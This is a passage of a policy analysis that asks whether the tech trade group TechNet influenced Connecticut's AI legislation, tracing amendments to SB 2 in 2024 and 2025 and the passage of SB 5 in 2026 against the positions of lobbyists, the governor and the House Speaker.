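SB 2 died in the House in both 2024 and 2025 because Governor Lamont opposed it and Speaker Matt Ritter, a fellow Democrat with power over which bills come to a vote, never called it. TechNet wanted the regulatory sections stopped, but so did many other groups and Lamont's own economic development department, so it is hard to tell how much difference TechNet made.

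### Access to the people who decided

TechNet had good access through Gilrein's seat on the AI Working Group and his testimony in both years. According to Miller, Maroney asked nearly every witness follow-up questions at the 2025 hearing and wanted specific objections to the definitions and enforcement rules.

Other groups also had access, including CBIA, which worked with the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering to survey more than 2,000 small businesses about AI. According to CBIA, two recommendations from that work went into the 2024 bill, one on high-performance computing and the other on research and student preparation. CBIA was claiming credit for itself, but it named the provisions. Gilrein's quoted testimony contains no similar claim for TechNet.

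Lobbying records could include spending information that would help to show how hard TechNet worked on the bill, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. In its guidance for 2023 and 2024, the Connecticut Office of State Ethics told anyone spending $3,000 or more on lobbying in a calendar year to register.

### Changes to the text in 2024

TechNet's opposition failed at the first stage, in March, when the committee kept the bill's regulatory sections and strengthened enforcement. The committee's version would have let job applicants complain to the state's human rights commission if they thought a hiring tool had discriminated against them. CBIA called this a "back-door private right of action". The committee also added duties to mark and disclose AI-generated content.

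Businesses did better with the Senate's amendment of 17 April, which removed enforcement through the human rights commission and left the attorney general as the only enforcer. Companies would no longer have had to report discrimination that was merely likely, only discrimination they found had happened. But the amendment also gave applicants a right to appeal.

One of the April changes fits Gilrein's testimony fairly well. He had warned against standards inconsistent with international ones, and the amendment let companies base their risk management policies on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But this was a small addition to a framework that TechNet wanted to postpone altogether.

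The amendment of 24 April went further. Its biggest change, according to *Connecticut's AI Adventure* by MultiState, a service that tracks state legislation, was to remove the duties on developers of general-purpose models. A new working group would have recommended rules for those models instead. TechNet had wanted much the same for all of sections 1 to 7, with more study before any law. Besides the exception for small employers, the Senate added exemptions for banks that complied with banking regulations and for anti-fraud and cybersecurity software. Gilrein did not mention any of these in the extracts that CBIA published.

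MultiState linked these amendments to Google's move to neutrality and to the support from Microsoft and IBM. IBM published a column praising the bill as a "beacon of foresight and balanced regulation". Google's change of position is awkward for TechNet, which has counted Google among its members. Gilrein was speaking about the February draft and may have liked the April version better. Or the large companies may have negotiated the changes they needed for themselves.

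Ritter had warned Maroney to deal with the Lamont administration's concerns about the first seven sections, which gave him a more pressing reason to compromise than anything Gilrein told the committee. Gilrein had singled out the same sections, but that is weak evidence of influence. Those sections contained most of the rules for private companies, so anyone who objected to regulating business would have named them.

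### Changes to the text in 2025

The committee revised several definitions in March 2025, and some of the new wording resembled what TechNet wanted in Maryland. The committee's report attributes the revisions only to "various stakeholders" and the hearing testimony.

The Senate made the big cuts on 14 May, and several match detailed requests from other groups. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade group with more than 1,200 member companies, wrote to Maroney the day before the hearing. It opposed the new duties on general-purpose models and raised concerns about the "integrator" category (CTA, 2025). It also wanted companies to repeat an impact assessment only after substantially modifying a system, instead of every year. The State Privacy and Security Coalition asked the committee to delete the terms "integrator" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence model". The Senate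 removed the rules on both, along with the impact assessments.

The closest match between a request and a change to the bill in either year involved hospitals. The Connecticut Hospital Association raised concerns in its 2024 testimony, *SB 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence*. In 2025 it joined Connecticut Children's Medical Center, Middlesex Health and Trinity Health in asking for a health care exemption, and the Senate took health care out of the bill. Gilrein did not mention health care in the quoted remarks.

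The amendment also addressed many of Gilrein's complaints, including those about the disclosures. But Maroney told Pluribus News that he made the cuts because he prioritised a strong bipartisan vote, which he hoped would help the bill in the House. His first revision that day had met resistance, even though it would have shielded companies from punitive damages if they followed a recognised governance framework.

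Some Democrats thought the bill had lost too much. Senator Gary Winfield of New Haven voted for it but told the Senate that it now had "a glaring hole in it", according to CT Mirror. Four Republican senators co-sponsored the amendment.

The table sets the main changes beside TechNet's known positions and those of other groups.

| Change | TechNet's nearest position | Other groups and companies |
|---|---|---|
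| April 2024: attorney general becomes sole enforcer | None in the quoted testimony | CBIA called it a "major positive change" |
| April 2024: companies may follow an international AI standard | Wanted alignment with international standards | The State Privacy and Security Coalition wanted the bill closer to the working group's recommendations |
| April 2024: working group replaces duties on general-purpose models | Wanted all of sections 1 to 7 held | Google became neutral; Microsoft and IBM came out in favour |
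| May 2025: health care removed | None in the quoted remarks | Hospitals asked for an exemption |
| May 2025: integrator and general-purpose model rules removed | General complaint about burdens on a young industry | CTA and the State Privacy and Security Coalition objected to both |
| May 2025: developers' disclosures and impact assessments removed | Opposed disclosing proprietary information and reports of little use to the public | Chamber of Progress said impact assessments could reveal sensitive business information |
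| May 2025: duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination removed | Preferred existing laws | Lamont's administration and Chamber of Progress also preferred existing laws |

Neither MultiState nor Pluribus News credits TechNet with any of these changes. CBIA attributed the 2025 cuts to "pushback from numerous industries" and also mentioned the Lamont administration's concerns. TechNet may well have been part of that pushback, but nothing in the amendments suggests its influence the way the health care exemption suggests the hospitals' influence.

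### How the 2024 bill died

About a week before the Senate voted, Ritter made clear that he was unlikely to call the bill for a vote unless Maroney won the Lamont administration's support, CT Mirror reported. Maroney offered a narrower version on 22 April. Lamont's office replied that the governor was still concerned, but the Senate passed the bill two days later.

Ritter then put the decision back on Lamont, saying that if the administration wanted him to hold the bill, it would "have to say, 'We would veto the bill'". Connecticut Public reported that Lamont generally disliked explicit veto threats, and that Ritter could spare him one by not calling a vote.

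In early May, Lamont told reporters that he would veto the bill. The decision not to hold a vote came shortly afterwards, according to CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024). On 7 May, Maroney said the bill would not advance, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024) attributed this to a standoff between Ritter and Lamont. The session ended at midnight the next day, so Lamont never had to veto the bill.

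Lamont gave his reasons to a local news outlet, and Fortune's newsletter repeated them in Lazzaro (2024), *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*. He was not convinced that 50 states should each write their own rules, or that Connecticut should go first. He feared AI startups would choose Georgia or Texas instead. He also thought the bill was moving too fast, after two weeks of intense rewriting.

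Like Lamont, Gilrein had argued for delay and warned about competitiveness, but he wanted to wait for federal agencies to finish their work. Lamont said that if the federal government did not take the lead, perhaps the states should, provided they acted together. Common rules adopted by a dozen states might have satisfied Lamont but still been the kind of regulation that TechNet had asked Connecticut to postpone.

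Lamont could easily have reached his view without TechNet. He is a former businessman, as Newsday (2024) pointed out. His economic development department told legislators that some of the rules could hinder early-stage companies, and Republican senators called the bill premature. Gilrein may have influenced state officials in private, perhaps through the working group, but the similarity between his arguments and Lamont's is not evidence that he did.

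The press paid more attention to CTA than to TechNet. Connecticut Public named CTA as an opponent when the Senate passed the bill. Lazzaro wrote that industry opposition had "seemingly had an effect", and cited a three-page letter from CTA warning of strict obligations reaching "far beyond Connecticut". She did not report that Lamont or any legislator had acted on the letter, so this is weak evidence even for CTA's influence.

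The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wrote to Ritter, who controlled whether the House voted on SB 2. It urged the House not to take up the bill that term and to allow more time for review. The letter cited an estimate that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but that estimate did not measure SB 2's effect on Connecticut. The House did not take up the bill that term. But the Chamber wrote after the Senate vote, when Ritter had already said that he would probably not call the bill without Lamont's support. The letter may have made him more determined, but it cannot explain why he set that condition.

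### How the 2025 bill died

The Senate removed most of the rules that TechNet disliked before the 2025 bill reached the House. If those rules had been the main obstacle, removing them should have made the bill much more likely to pass.

For a day or so, Lamont seemed to soften. Before the Senate vote, he had complained of a "patchwork quilt of regulations" and said that the state's consumer protection laws were already strong. The next day he called the Senate's changes "constructive" and said he would look at them. Ritter was also open to a vote if Maroney and the administration reached a deal. "We'd love to run the bill," he said (Craven, 2025, *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*).

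The session ended on 4 June without a House vote. CT Mirror reported that the House had not taken up the bill after Lamont threatened a veto. Maroney's office gave the same explanation in the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Trump's Push to Ban State Level AI Regulation* (2025).

But Ritter had doubts too. At a business forum on 24 June, he said he struggled with the idea of Connecticut being the first state to regulate AI, and joked, "Are we going to regulate the moon next?" (Krechevsky 2025, *At HBJ event, Lamont, Dem, GOP leaders express skepticism on AI regulation*). He worried that businesses would avoid locating in the only state with such rules, although Colorado already had a similar law. Even with Lamont's support, the bill might have had trouble with the Speaker.

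O'Keefe, Lamont's economic development commissioner, was much closer to the decision than Gilrein. He told the committee that the regulatory sections could have a "chilling effect" and that companies might leave Connecticut instead of complying. If the federal government did not act, he preferred a regional approach. Lamont used similar arguments. O'Keefe may have persuaded him or may have been presenting the governor's position, but in either case Lamont's arguments can be explained without TechNet's influence.

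The technology industry was divided over the bill, so Lamont was not simply giving the industry what it wanted. Workday, for example, accepted the bill's framework. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, supported risk management programmes and impact assessments, and told the committee that it appreciated the attorney general's exclusive power to enforce the bill.

Legislators did pass some of the less disputed measures that year. CT Mirror reported that a separate law criminalised deepfake revenge porn and funded AI education. These measures were close to what Gilrein had proposed in 2024.

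### The law that passed in 2026

The next year, Maroney's committee brought forward Senate Bill 5 (SB 5), which became the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), Public Act 26-15. The Senate passed it 32–4 and the House 131–17, and Lamont signed it in late May. The four senators who voted no were the same four Republicans who had opposed SB 2 in 2025, so Senate support had not grown. This time, though, Ritter's House held a vote and Lamont agreed to sign.

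The main idea the new law kept from SB 2 was telling people when software helps make decisions about their jobs. According to Mondaq (2026), the law covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in making or materially influencing an employment decision. It would therefore probably cover our manufacturer's scoring tool. The employment rules apply to systems that companies deploy on or after 1 October 2027. Lawmakers said small businesses would not be liable if an outside vendor used AI in the hiring process.

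The law requires much less of employers than the 2024 bill would have. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, point out that its employment rules focus on disclosure and do not require risk assessments or internal governance. It also does not address "algorithmic discrimination". The law does not require a company to check a tool for discrimination before using it, although the Republican Dave Rutigliano said during the House debate that it was "illegal for AI to discriminate" in hiring.

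The law also covers subjects that were not central to SB 2. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) describes rules for companion chatbots and for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have ways to detect and respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. Employers that announce mass layoffs must say in their notices to the state whether the layoffs are related to AI.

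These additions help to explain why Lamont accepted the bill. His spokeswoman praised its "commonsense protections" and said he had made protecting residents, especially children, a priority that session (Keating, 2026, *CT adding artificial intelligence regulations*). The bill gave Lamont something he wanted and left out the impact assessments and duties of care that had troubled him in SB 2. His earlier worry about a patchwork of state laws remained. CT Mirror reported that spring that the Trump administration was still discouraging states from regulating AI and arguing for a single national standard.

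Trade groups also fought SB 5. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had raised concerns about SB 2 (CCIA, 2024), but it told the committee outright that it opposed SB 5 (CCIA, 2026). CTA objected to another layer of state law and to inconsistent definitions. NetChoice, another group of online businesses, asked Lamont to veto the bill on 6 May, after both chambers had passed it (*Veto Request Letter on Connecticut SB 5, An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026), but he signed it.

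TechNet's position on SB 5 is unclear, but the other groups' failure to stop it suggests that trade association opposition could not block an AI bill in Connecticut once Lamont supported it. But SB 5 required less of employers, so companies may not have fought it as hard. Years of pressure from industry groups, including TechNet, may also have helped to produce the narrower bill.

Maroney and the Senate's Democratic leaders still want stricter rules. In a July 2026 statement, Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026) called for the 2027 legislature to follow New York, California and Illinois in setting tougher public safety requirements for AI developers.
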